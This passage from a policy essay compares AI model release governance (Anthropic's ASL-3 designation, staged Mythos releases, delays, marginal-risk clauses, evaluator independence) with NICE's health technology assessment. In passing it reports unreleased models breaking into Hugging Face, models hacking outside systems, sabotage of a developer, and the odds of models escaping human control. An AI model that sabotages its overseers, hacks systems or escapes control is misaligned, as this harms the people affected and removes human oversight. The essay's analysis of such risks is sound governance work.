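In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. This was a precautionary designation, in which a developer treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't show that the model hasn't. In this case, the threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use weapons of mass destruction.

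Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company released Opus 4 with the stronger protections while it continued to evaluate the model. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks related to these weapons, and some outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic also found that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold.

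The precaution was practical partly because Anthropic had prepared for it. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model whether or not that model needed them, so that it would be ready early and could start finding flaws. The new filters had moderate drawbacks. They blocked some legitimate requests and used extra computing power, though vetted organisations could get exemptions. In Ruth and Tom's example, if filters reduced the benefit from 1 to 0.95 and the possible loss from 99 to 10, the limit would rise from 1% to almost 9%, and the board could release the model despite its 5% doubt.

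A model given a precautionary designation still needs testing. Anthropic had to conclude that Opus 4 did not require the even stricter ASL-4 protections. It also said it might return to the weaker protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need more. By February 2026, however, it had committed to keeping its protections against known weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. Such precautions are easier to keep than to remove because more capable models soon arrive.

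#### Staged release of the Mythos models

Anthropic was more restrictive in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, considered the restriction reasonable. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the software industry needed time to prepare.

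According to the system card, this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", so no threshold forced it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do i think* thought it too pessimistic to conclude that the policy had failed to control the release. The commenter's reading was that Anthropic saw a specific threat and limited the release to deal with it. On either reading, a company that restricts a model at its own discretion can lift the restriction the same way, and outsiders have no agreed condition to check.

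By June, Anthropic had released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.1, which it described as having the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model it had released.

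Anthropic said it would use its findings on Mythos Preview to inform later releases and their safeguards. A trial with trusted partners can show how much a model helps defenders and which legitimate tasks a filter would block. It provides little evidence about misuse, because its participants are the people least likely to attempt it. A developer still needs red-teamers to test how well the safeguards would prevent misuse by the public.

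#### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed several delays in an essay. News reports partly ran them together, but they applied to different stages of a model's life:

- **Training.** Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, it mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay.
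- **Public release.** It paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes this passage, although the six weeks in the headline belong to the training delay.
- **Use by staff.** It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while testing continued and staff strengthened the monitoring.

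*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. The company might extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low. Slowing progress was not the delay's main purpose, however, and the six weeks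 were worthwhile if the weights are much harder to steal in January, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including limits on the pace of AI development. Johnson reports that Amodei was open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but preferred to block new models until their safeguards catch up, since this rewards companies for building safer technology. Lifland prefers the limits on computing power. They disagree partly over how to judge whether safeguards have caught up, which Lifland expects to remain contested given the state of risk assessment. A limit on computing power applies even if nobody can tell whether a particular model is dangerous, but for the same reason it also slows work that would have been safe.

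#### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer that doubts whether a model is safe for the public may let only its own staff use it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November 2026 that people at both companies were debating whether to do this with all future frontier models. Outsiders might then benefit from the models' abilities only through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. Others at the companies wanted to stop training new models.

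Internal use means fewer people could misuse a model, but it doesn't reduce the risk to the zero that the decision rule assumes for withholding. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic again considered how a model might sabotage the organisation that uses it.

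A board should therefore estimate the benefit and possible loss of internal use separately, as it would for any other release. It can also divide internal use into stages. Anthropic said it would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to require perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland projects that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout. Either wait would give testers time with a model before it influenced its successors.

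### Intermediate answers in health care

Health technology assessment bodies have turned "not yet" into several formal answers. NICE (2025) uses four for what it calls HealthTech, which covers devices, diagnostic tests and digital products, including AI. The AI equivalents in the last column are only approximate:

| NICE's answer | What it means | Nearest equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
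| Can be used | The evidence is good enough for routine use and NHS funding | General release |
| Can be used during the evidence generation period | The NHS may use and pay for the product while the company collects missing evidence | Restricted release with a review date |
| More research is needed | The evidence doesn't justify core NHS funding, so patients get the product only through research, the company or other funds | Access for evaluators and selected researchers |
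| Should not be used | The evidence doesn't support the benefits or value for money, and more of it is unlikely to help | Withholding the model |

The main purpose of early-use guidance is to consider products for the second answer. Managed access does a similar job for medicines. The Cancer Drugs Fund, for example, pays for promising drugs while companies gather more data.

NICE sets conditions for early use. Before the committee first meets, staff assess whether further studies could resolve the main uncertainties within three years. The committee then names the uncertainties that matter for its later decision, and NICE publishes a plan for resolving them. The company must organise the funding and collect the data. NICE checks after six months, after a year, and then annually. It can withdraw the recommendation if there are serious safety concerns, if the company isn't collecting evidence,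 or if the evidence won't answer the essential questions. When data collection ends, NICE reassesses the product for routine use.

According to *NICE's early value assessment* (Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, 2025), if the NHS waits for definitive evidence about a product, the company bears the financial risk, and patients miss out if the product turns out to be good. If the NHS adopts the product early, more of the risk falls on patients, including those who lose other care. With AI, many of the people who bear the risk of early release are not customers. For example, someone may use a model to attack a hospital that never bought it.

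The products in NICE's early-use guidance are typically low-risk, such as a digital addition to a rehabilitation programme. Lovell and colleagues warn that a low-risk product can do as much total harm as a high-risk one if enough people use it. This warning applies to a model with hundreds of millions of users, but it doesn't make NICE's procedure suitable for a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

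### Whether the promised evidence arrives

The record so far should worry anyone who wants to copy these arrangements. Lovell and colleagues, who all work for a group that assesses products for NICE, counted 21 early assessments by May 2025. Nineteen had led to recommendations for further evidence, and 17 of those had published plans. Most plans gave the company three years to collect the evidence. By October 2025, no company had finished collecting evidence for its product, and the first reassessments were due in 2026.

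For medicines, which have a longer history of such data requests, Lovell and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one of them about the Cancer Drugs Fund, and describe widespread failure to comply. Some of the data that companies did collect didn't address the key uncertainties, and data quality varied greatly. Lovell and colleagues fear the same will happen with early-use products. They found no agreed quality standards for the data and no clear penalty for collecting it badly, apart from a greater risk of rejection later.

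These findings are about the data and don't show how often NICE has withdrawn a medicine after a conditional period. Reversing an approval is probably harder than refusing it would have been. Lovell and colleagues note that hospitals can't recover what they spent on training and computer systems, and may have to pay more to take a product out of use.

Incentives explain some of this. A company whose product is already in use gains little from a study with favorable results but could lose a great deal if the results are unfavorable. An AI developer that has released a model subject to conditions is in the same position, and it also controls most of the data about misuse.

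### What a conditional release needs

Suppose Ruth and Tom's board offers its model only to vetted security firms because it doubts that the filters are good enough for a public release. The board knows from its earlier estimates of harm that the filters must stop at least 75% of attackers.

The board first needs a question that someone can answer, such as "Do the filters stop at least 75% of attackers who can keep trying for four weeks?" "Is the model safe?" is too broad. Since the vetted firms have no reason to attack the filters, the board hires 100 red-teamers. If the filters stop 85 of them, the true rate is probably between 77% and 91%, so the board can answer yes, provided the red-teamers are about as skilled as real attackers. If the filters stop 80, the range is 71% to 87%, which includes rates below 75%, so the board needs a larger test. It could use value-of-information analysis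 to estimate in advance whether that test would be worth the cost. NICE doesn't require this analysis for early-use products, although Lovell and colleagues recommend considering it and including the cost of reversing a decision.

The release also needs a deadline. NICE's three years would be too long for most AI models, because at the rate METR measured in November 2026, the length of task that models can complete would double ten times in that period. But a very early assessment has little evidence to work with. Lovell and colleagues cite "Buxton's law", which says it is always too early to evaluate a technology rigorously until suddenly it is too late. Ruth and Tom's board might allow ten weeks, enough for the four-week test, repairs to the filters and a second test.

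The exact length of the ten-week period matters less than what happens if it ends without an answer. If the vetted firms keep their access, or the board opens the model to everyone, the company benefits from not finding out. Access should therefore shrink or end unless the board renews it on the basis of new evidence. This keeps the burden of proof on the developer, whereas an open-ended condition gradually shifts it to the critics.

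Finally, the developer must be able to withdraw the model. NICE tells health services negotiating the length and price of contracts to bear in mind that an early-use recommendation may change. An AI developer could likewise sell only short contracts for a conditionally released model and keep its previous model running so that customers can return to it. Before release, it should also write down which test results would end the release and who can switch the model off. If the board already knows that the company couldn't afford to withdraw the model in ten weeks' time, it should treat the release as permanent and demand the evidence needed for a permanent release now.

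## Whether benefits and competitors' models should count

The rule for releasing a model under doubt compared release with withholding, which it valued at 0, but attacks continue when a company withholds a model. Suppose Ruth and Tom's board agrees that criminals would use its new model in 40 successful attacks on hospitals a year, and that 35 of those would have succeeded anyway with a competitor's model. The company's limit is 10 such attacks a year.

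Tom judges absolute risk, meaning all the harm people would do with the model. He would withhold it because 40 attacks is over the limit. Ruth judges only marginal risk, the 5 attacks that would not otherwise have succeeded, and would release it. Helen, another board member, wants to weigh the harm against the benefits. She points out that the model would help hospitals prevent 25 attacks a year. Hospitals can also use the competitor's model, which would prevent 22 of those 25, so release prevents 3 extra attacks and causes 5. If the board ignores the competitor, the model prevents 25 attacks and causes 40. Release prevents more attacks than it causes only if the board subtracts the competitor's share from the harm but not from the benefit, which means comparing 25 with 5.

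### The case for each position

The main attraction of judging absolute risk is that a company can't excuse its own model by pointing at someone else's. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths. A company can also estimate absolute risk without knowing how well its rivals' filters work. But the estimate doesn't show what withholding the model would achieve. Tom's decision would prevent 5 attacks, not 40, and might lose the company customers and influence.

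For this kind of reason, Anthropic gave up a commitment based on absolute risk. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls the difficulty a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Companies have some reason to fear acting alone. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026 and Anthropic made no similar promise, an analyst told Axios that this would most likely help Anthropic reach artificial general intelligence first.

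Weighing benefits seems unavoidable, since a company that counted only risk would never release anything. The difficulty is deciding which benefits to count. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic tried to count only benefits beyond those the industry would provide anyway, which avoids Helen's mistake. It listed discounts of 70–75% for non-profits, tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous four weeks, safety techniques that other companies could copy, and advice to governments.

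Most of these benefits come from Anthropic's being a leading AI company. They would hardly change if it released a particular model to vetted users instead of the public, so they can't help it choose between the two. The harms weighed against them are also incomplete. Anthropic acknowledged that its work may speed up the whole industry, but treated this as a caveat that was hard to analyse. In its August report, it again concluded that its development of AI passed a cost-benefit test. "They would think that," wrote Mowshowitz, who could see both sides of the argument but thought Anthropic couldn't be objective about it.

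### What the companies' clauses say

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in version 3.4, allows the company to go ahead partly because its marginal risk is small. If it does so while judging that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, its risk report must also cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
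- the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or building more capable ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report as well as the chief executive. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge significant absolute risk from its models even when it thinks their marginal contribution is small. These commitments make it harder for Anthropic to rely on marginal risk without others noticing, but Anthropic itself judges whether the industry's risk is high and whether marginal risk played a major role.

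The policy also contains three promises that depend on competitors. In the first two, a "highly capable" model is one that could dramatically accelerate AI research.

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
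| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, with delays if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The most likely situation falls between the first two rows. Several companies have similar models, and at least one of them is careless or too secretive for anyone to know whether it is careful. Neither promise to delay then applies, so Anthropic may pause but doesn't have to. According to Williams and Freund, the policy's starting point has changed from strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if competitors lacked them to weaker safeguards that it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear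 lead.

OpenAI's clause lets it lower its requirements for a kind of ability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level for that ability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports its claim that they are.

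The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer limits how far a company can lower its own. If every company followed it, none could fall below the least careful one, but all could fall almost to that level. Another part of the framework is looser because it lets OpenAI's advisory group consider the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. The group could therefore judge weaker safeguards sufficient without invoking the clause or meeting its conditions.

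OpenAI is stricter about capability. It decides whether a model has reached High in biology by comparing the help the model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. A competitor's release can't move that baseline, so a model can still reach High after another company has released an equally dangerous one. By contrast, according to Williams and colleagues, a model reached Meta's critical threshold only if the catastrophe in question would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this meant that once one company had released a sufficiently dangerous model, no equivalent model could cross the threshold.

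Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors. Google DeepMind, for example, said it might relax its security for a model that was no more capable than public models with weaker security.

### How five small increases add up

Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year without help from AI. Five developers then release models one after another. Each developer compares the world just before its release with the world just after, and finds that its model increases attacks by 10%. Each developer's policy treats an increase of up to 10% as small.

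| After the release by | Attacks per year | Increase the developer reports |
|---|---:|---:|
| Developer A | 110 | 10% |
| Developer B | 121 | 10% |
| Developer C | 133 | 10% |
| Developer D | 146 | 10% |
| Developer E | 161 | 10% |

All five have told the truth, and attacks have risen by 61%. Williams and colleagues call this gradual build-up a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also warn of a sudden version, in which one company drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow.

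If all the developers had measured from the original 100, the growth would have been obvious. If a regulator had set a limit of 130 attacks for the whole industry, A and B could have released their models, but C would have needed better safeguards. Such a limit stops the total from growing but gives all the available room to whichever companies release first. The regulator would have to decide whether A should tighten its safeguards to make room for C.

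A related problem arises when the models have already been released. If any one of five models is enough for an attacker, each developer can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would prevent nothing. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. No single mine could have saved the worker by taking precautions, but courts in some places would still hold every mine liable.

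Even a single developer's claim that its marginal risk is small can be wrong. For the claim to hold, the developer must know what a competitor's model can do and how well that model's safeguards work. Companies struggle to establish this even about their own models, and they keep some safeguards secret. Attackers must also know about the competitor's model and be able to switch to it easily. Finally, the two models must be no more useful together than either is alone, a condition Williams and colleagues consider unlikely to be met.

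For some dangers, a new model adds nearly its full risk even if competitors already offer similar ones. If each of five models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵). Harm from bad medical advice also grows with the number of people using unsafe models. The marginal-risk argument is strongest when anyone can already download an equally capable model. Its developer can't recall it, so guarding a similar model against theft achieves little. If the competitor hosts its model, it could soon fix its weak filters, and a developer that had lowered its own safeguards because of them would no longer have a justification.

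### Why the comparison works for a health budget

Health technology assessment is comparative throughout. NICE compares a new medicine with the care patients already receive and, through the cost-effectiveness ratio, with what the money would otherwise buy. Ruth could reasonably ask why AI models should be judged differently.

One difference is the purpose of the comparison. A costly new medicine has to improve on existing care to be worth its price, so if existing care gets better, the new medicine has to be better too. A marginal-risk clause lets a developer justify weaker safeguards by showing that another developer's are worse, and doesn't require it to improve on its competitors' safety. NICE also chooses the comparator before the company submits its evidence, while an AI developer chooses its own.

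The other difference is who gains and who loses. When a health service pays for the new medicine, its patients benefit, but if it spends too much, its patients lose other care. The patients who lose may not be the ones who gain, and nobody asks them individually, but they all rely on the same service and might need the new medicine one day. A public body also makes the trade on their behalf under published rules. For these reasons, it is reasonable to subtract one group's loss from the other's gain.

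Suppose an AI model brings its customers $500 million in benefits, and criminals use it to do $100 million of damage to hospitals that never bought it. The net benefit is $400 million, but the hospitals bear the losses while the customers get the benefits. If the developer had to compensate the hospitals, it would at least have to count their losses when deciding whether to deploy the model. But compensation doesn't help people who die, and a company may not be able to pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

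Helen's argument is stronger when the benefit reaches the people at risk, for instance if defenders use the model to repair the same hospitals' software. A board should therefore record who receives each benefit and who bears each harm before adding them up. It should still consider marginal risk, which shows what a decision would change. But a small marginal risk doesn't entitle the developer to impose the harm.

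### A tolerance can change when the evidence does not

Someone still has to decide how much harm or cost is acceptable, and NICE's threshold shows how political that decision can be. In December 2025 the British and American governments announced an agreement under which Britain would pay more for new medicines and raise NICE's threshold, and the United States would exempt British medicines from tariffs. The standard range rose as agreed in April 2026, from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY, although no trial had shown that a year of healthy life was worth more than before.

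There are respectable arguments for the increase. NICE had used the old range for more than twenty years, while inflation steadily reduced its value. The few extra medicines a year that NICE expects to recommend matter a great deal to the patients who need them. A government may also legitimately care about exports and whether companies do research in Britain.

The argument against a higher limit is that the health service's budget is fixed, so money spent on a new medicine comes out of other care. In 2015 Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated that the health service gained one QALY for roughly every £13,000 of extra spending. If that is still about right, spending £35 million on a medicine that costs £35,000 per QALY gains 1,000 QALYs and loses about 2,700 elsewhere. The estimate is old and open to dispute, but the true figure would have to be almost three times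 as high for the gains to match the losses. A higher limit also lets companies ask more for medicines that NICE would have recommended anyway. Unlike the patients helped by a new medicine, those who lose other care will probably never know the reason.

#### The Enhertu decision

In 2024 NICE rejected Enhertu, a drug for several cancers, for patients with advanced breast cancer and low levels of a protein called HER2. It approved the drug for these patients in September 2026, after the threshold had risen and the drug's price had changed. The approval alone doesn't show that the new threshold made the difference, though supporters of the threshold can cite it as a success.

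Separating the two causes requires applying the old threshold to the new price and the new threshold to the old price. In its 2024 guidance, NICE multiplied the drug's health gains by 1.2 because the disease is severe. With that weight, the top of the old range corresponds to £36,000 per unweighted QALY (1.2 × £30,000), and the top of the new range to £42,000.

If the new price brought the unweighted ratio below £36,000, the drug could have passed without a higher threshold. If the ratio was already below £42,000 at the old price, the drug could have passed at the higher threshold without a discount. If the ratio fell from, say, £50,000 to £40,000, NICE needed both the discount and the higher threshold to approve the drug. Discounts are normally confidential, so outsiders who know only that the price fell can't tell which of these happened.

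An AI developer could create the same confusion by withholding a model, then improving its filters and raising its risk limit before releasing it. Outsiders wouldn't know whether the better filters had brought the risk below the old limit or the developer had decided to accept more risk. The developer can make this clear by publishing the result under both limits.

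## Who decides, and how conflicts of interest are handled

If a developer publishes its results under both limits, outsiders can see that it has relaxed its standard, but they can't overrule the developer. The four views also differ on whether anyone outside the company should be able to do so.

### Who holds which powers

Suppose Tom has lost the argument on his company's board, and the chief executive is about to release a model that Tom thinks should go only to vetted firms. Whether anyone else can step in depends on how the company divides up the work:

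| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designs the tests | Its own staff | Its own staff | Its own staff | The medicine's maker, though NICE's scope fixes the patients, outcomes and comparators that count |
| Runs them | Staff and invited outsiders | Staff and invited outsiders | Staff and invited outsiders | The maker |
| Reviews the results | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Staff, plus outside reviewers in some cases | Internal governance bodies | Independent academics |
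| Decides | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies | Independent appraisal committee |
| Can overrule or block | The board | The board, and in some cases the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Senior management | An appeal panel, which can send guidance back |
| Can formally object | Staff | Staff | Staff | The maker, patient groups and doctors' organisations |

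NICE also relies on trials that the company designed and ran. The main difference is that the people who check the evidence and make the recommendation don't work for the company.

Anthropic gives a dissenter like Tom some protection. Under version 3.0 of its policy, staff can report breaches to more than one person, including an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets an update on these reports every quarter, and staff contracts can't forbid raising safety concerns in public. But a release that Tom considers too risky may not breach the policy, and executives can ignore a warning. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

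The people who decide whether to release a model also have a lot to gain from releasing it. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he also sees the conflict of interest.

### How NICE handles interests

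NICE would not let anyone with such a stake vote. Its committee members declare financial interests, such as shares or consultancy fees, and non-financial ones, such as a published opinion on the treatment under review or a post in a group that campaigns for it. They also declare indirect interests, such as those of a close relative or an employer.

How much a member can take part depends on how closely their interest relates to the topic. In the appraisal of the lung medicine, a member who owned shares in the company would normally take no part. A member who had publicly argued for the medicine might answer questions but leave before the committee decided. A member whose university department had received money from the company for unrelated work might only have to declare the funding.

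The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public funder, pays the academics who criticise the company's submission. Companies pay NICE a fee for each appraisal, but the fee doesn't depend on the result, and companies can't choose their critics.

These rules would shut out some of the best-informed people, because doctors who have used a new medicine often did so in the company's own trial. This is why NICE lets clinical experts, patients and company representatives speak at its meetings but not vote. A panel on AI releases could likewise question a developer's engineers without giving them a vote.

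#### Whether financial ties change recommendations

In 2020 Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled studies of whether authors with ties to drug and device companies make more favourable recommendations. Clinical guidelines were 1.26 times as likely to be favourable when authors had such ties (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.69), and advisory committee reports were 1.20 times as likely (0.99 to 1.45). Both intervals include 1, so chance could explain either result, but the combined figure for guidelines, committee reports, opinion articles and literature reviews was 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44).

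Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study of FDA advisory committees examined about 15 years of individual votes. Members with no financial ties voted for the company's product about 52% of the time, and members with ties only to that company about 63%. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone voted for its product about 84% of the time. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

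Companies may hire advisers who already like their products, so the money may not have changed anyone's mind, but a committee full of such advisers would still lean towards the company. For AI, the finding about competitors suggests that an evaluator that works for several rival developers is less worrying than one that works for a single developer. But rivals share some interests, such as avoiding strict regulation, and having more clients doesn't cancel those out.

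#### The ME/CFS guideline

NICE's most bitter recent dispute, over the treatment of ME/CFS, had little to do with company money. ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome) is a long-term illness in which slight exertion can leave patients much worse for days. In 2007 NICE recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and graded exercise therapy, in which patients raise their activity step by step. It postponed a new guideline in August 2021, after several committee members resigned and doctors' organisations objected. That October it concluded that graded exercise is harmful and doctors should not offer it, and that cognitive behavioural therapy can support patients but not cure them.

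Peter White and 50 other researchers then listed eight "anomalies" in the guideline and accused NICE of "deviating from usual scientific standards". Three of their complaints matter most here:

- NICE made post-exertional malaise essential to the diagnosis. It then had less confidence in trials that hadn't required the symptom, which in GRADE's terms made them indirect evidence. The critics say this downgraded nearly thirty years of research.
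- NICE gave too much weight to patient surveys and interviews about harm, and too little to trials.
- NICE rejected a therapy with fixed increases in exercise, whereas therapists in the trials had agreed each increase with the patient.

Vink and Partyka-Vink defend the guideline in *The PACE Trial's GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature* (2025). They point out that NICE had already told doctors in its 2007 guideline to reconsider the diagnosis if a patient lacked this symptom, and that two of the 51 critics helped write that guideline. They argue that the therapists' manual from PACE, the largest trial, did prescribe fixed increases. They also say trials of both therapies found no objective improvement, regardless of how researchers defined the illness.

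Both sides had something at stake. Eight of the critics had worked on PACE, and Vink and Partyka-Vink say many of the 51 had built careers on these therapies. NICE's committee included lay members with experience of the illness, who could hardly be neutral about a treatment that many patients blame for making them worse. Rules about shares and fees don't help when nearly everyone who knows the subject has taken a side. In that situation, whoever picks the committee strongly influences the result. An AI panel would face the same problem with researchers who have publicly called for a pause or dismissed the dangers.

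NICE's procedure didn't end the argument, but the evidence reviews NICE published were detailed enough for critics to make eight specific objections and for their opponents to answer each one.

### How much outside testers may see

Outsiders already test AI models before release. Some are private firms under contract, such as Irregular, which tested Astra, and others are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They depend on the developer for access and often get little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three levels of access:

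| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box": evaluators send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | "Grey-box": they also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | "White-box": they can examine all the internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

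The levels are meant to define "appropriate" access, which the EU's code of practice asks for without explaining. Evaluators with deeper access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. For example, in a test that an evaluator at AL1 couldn't run, METR found that a little extra training tripled the models' scores for following instructions about their own reasoning.

It also creates risks for the developer. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or ways to get round the filters, and one who works for several developers could carry knowledge between them. This second risk counts against multi-client evaluators, who look better on conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage the risks as other industries do, for instance with temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. Still, METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public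 models, but METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Even full access to a finished model comes too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the break-in is a good example.

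In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. That month Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as one of these evaluators. In October it announced that a METR team had started work, and that Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, whose virology test several developers use. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it, and talk to staff. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

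#### How independent they are

Anthropic requires outside reviewers of its risk reports to be independent. Neither the reviewing organisation, the people doing the review, nor anyone above them may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and none of these people may have a family member, partner or housemate who works there. Reviewers receive the report, with almost nothing redacted, within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may criticise the report, the redactions and Anthropic's conduct.

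The financial rule is about as strict as NICE's, but other rules have gaps. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, in consultation with its board and the trust. The reviewers should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their success, so a firm that earned 90% of its income from these companies could still qualify. Review is compulsory only if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that could dramatically accelerate research.

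For embedded evaluators, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise rules out equity in the company and financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture does not seem to meet this standard. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither arrangement exists yet. NICE's system shows that such an arrangement is possible, because a public body can pay the critics even when companies pay fees.

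METR takes no payment from Anthropic and has raised about $71 million in funding commitments. But *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's rules for reviewers exclude partners and housemates but not friends.

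OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of Altman's September promise of employee-level access. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which to Mowshowitz looks a lot like contract work.

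### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best test so far of what inside access can achieve. The two had already worked together on Anthropic's February risk report, which rated the risk from automated research "very low". That rating relied partly on a survey of staff who used Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". With only the report to go on, METR would probably have rejected the rating. It accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

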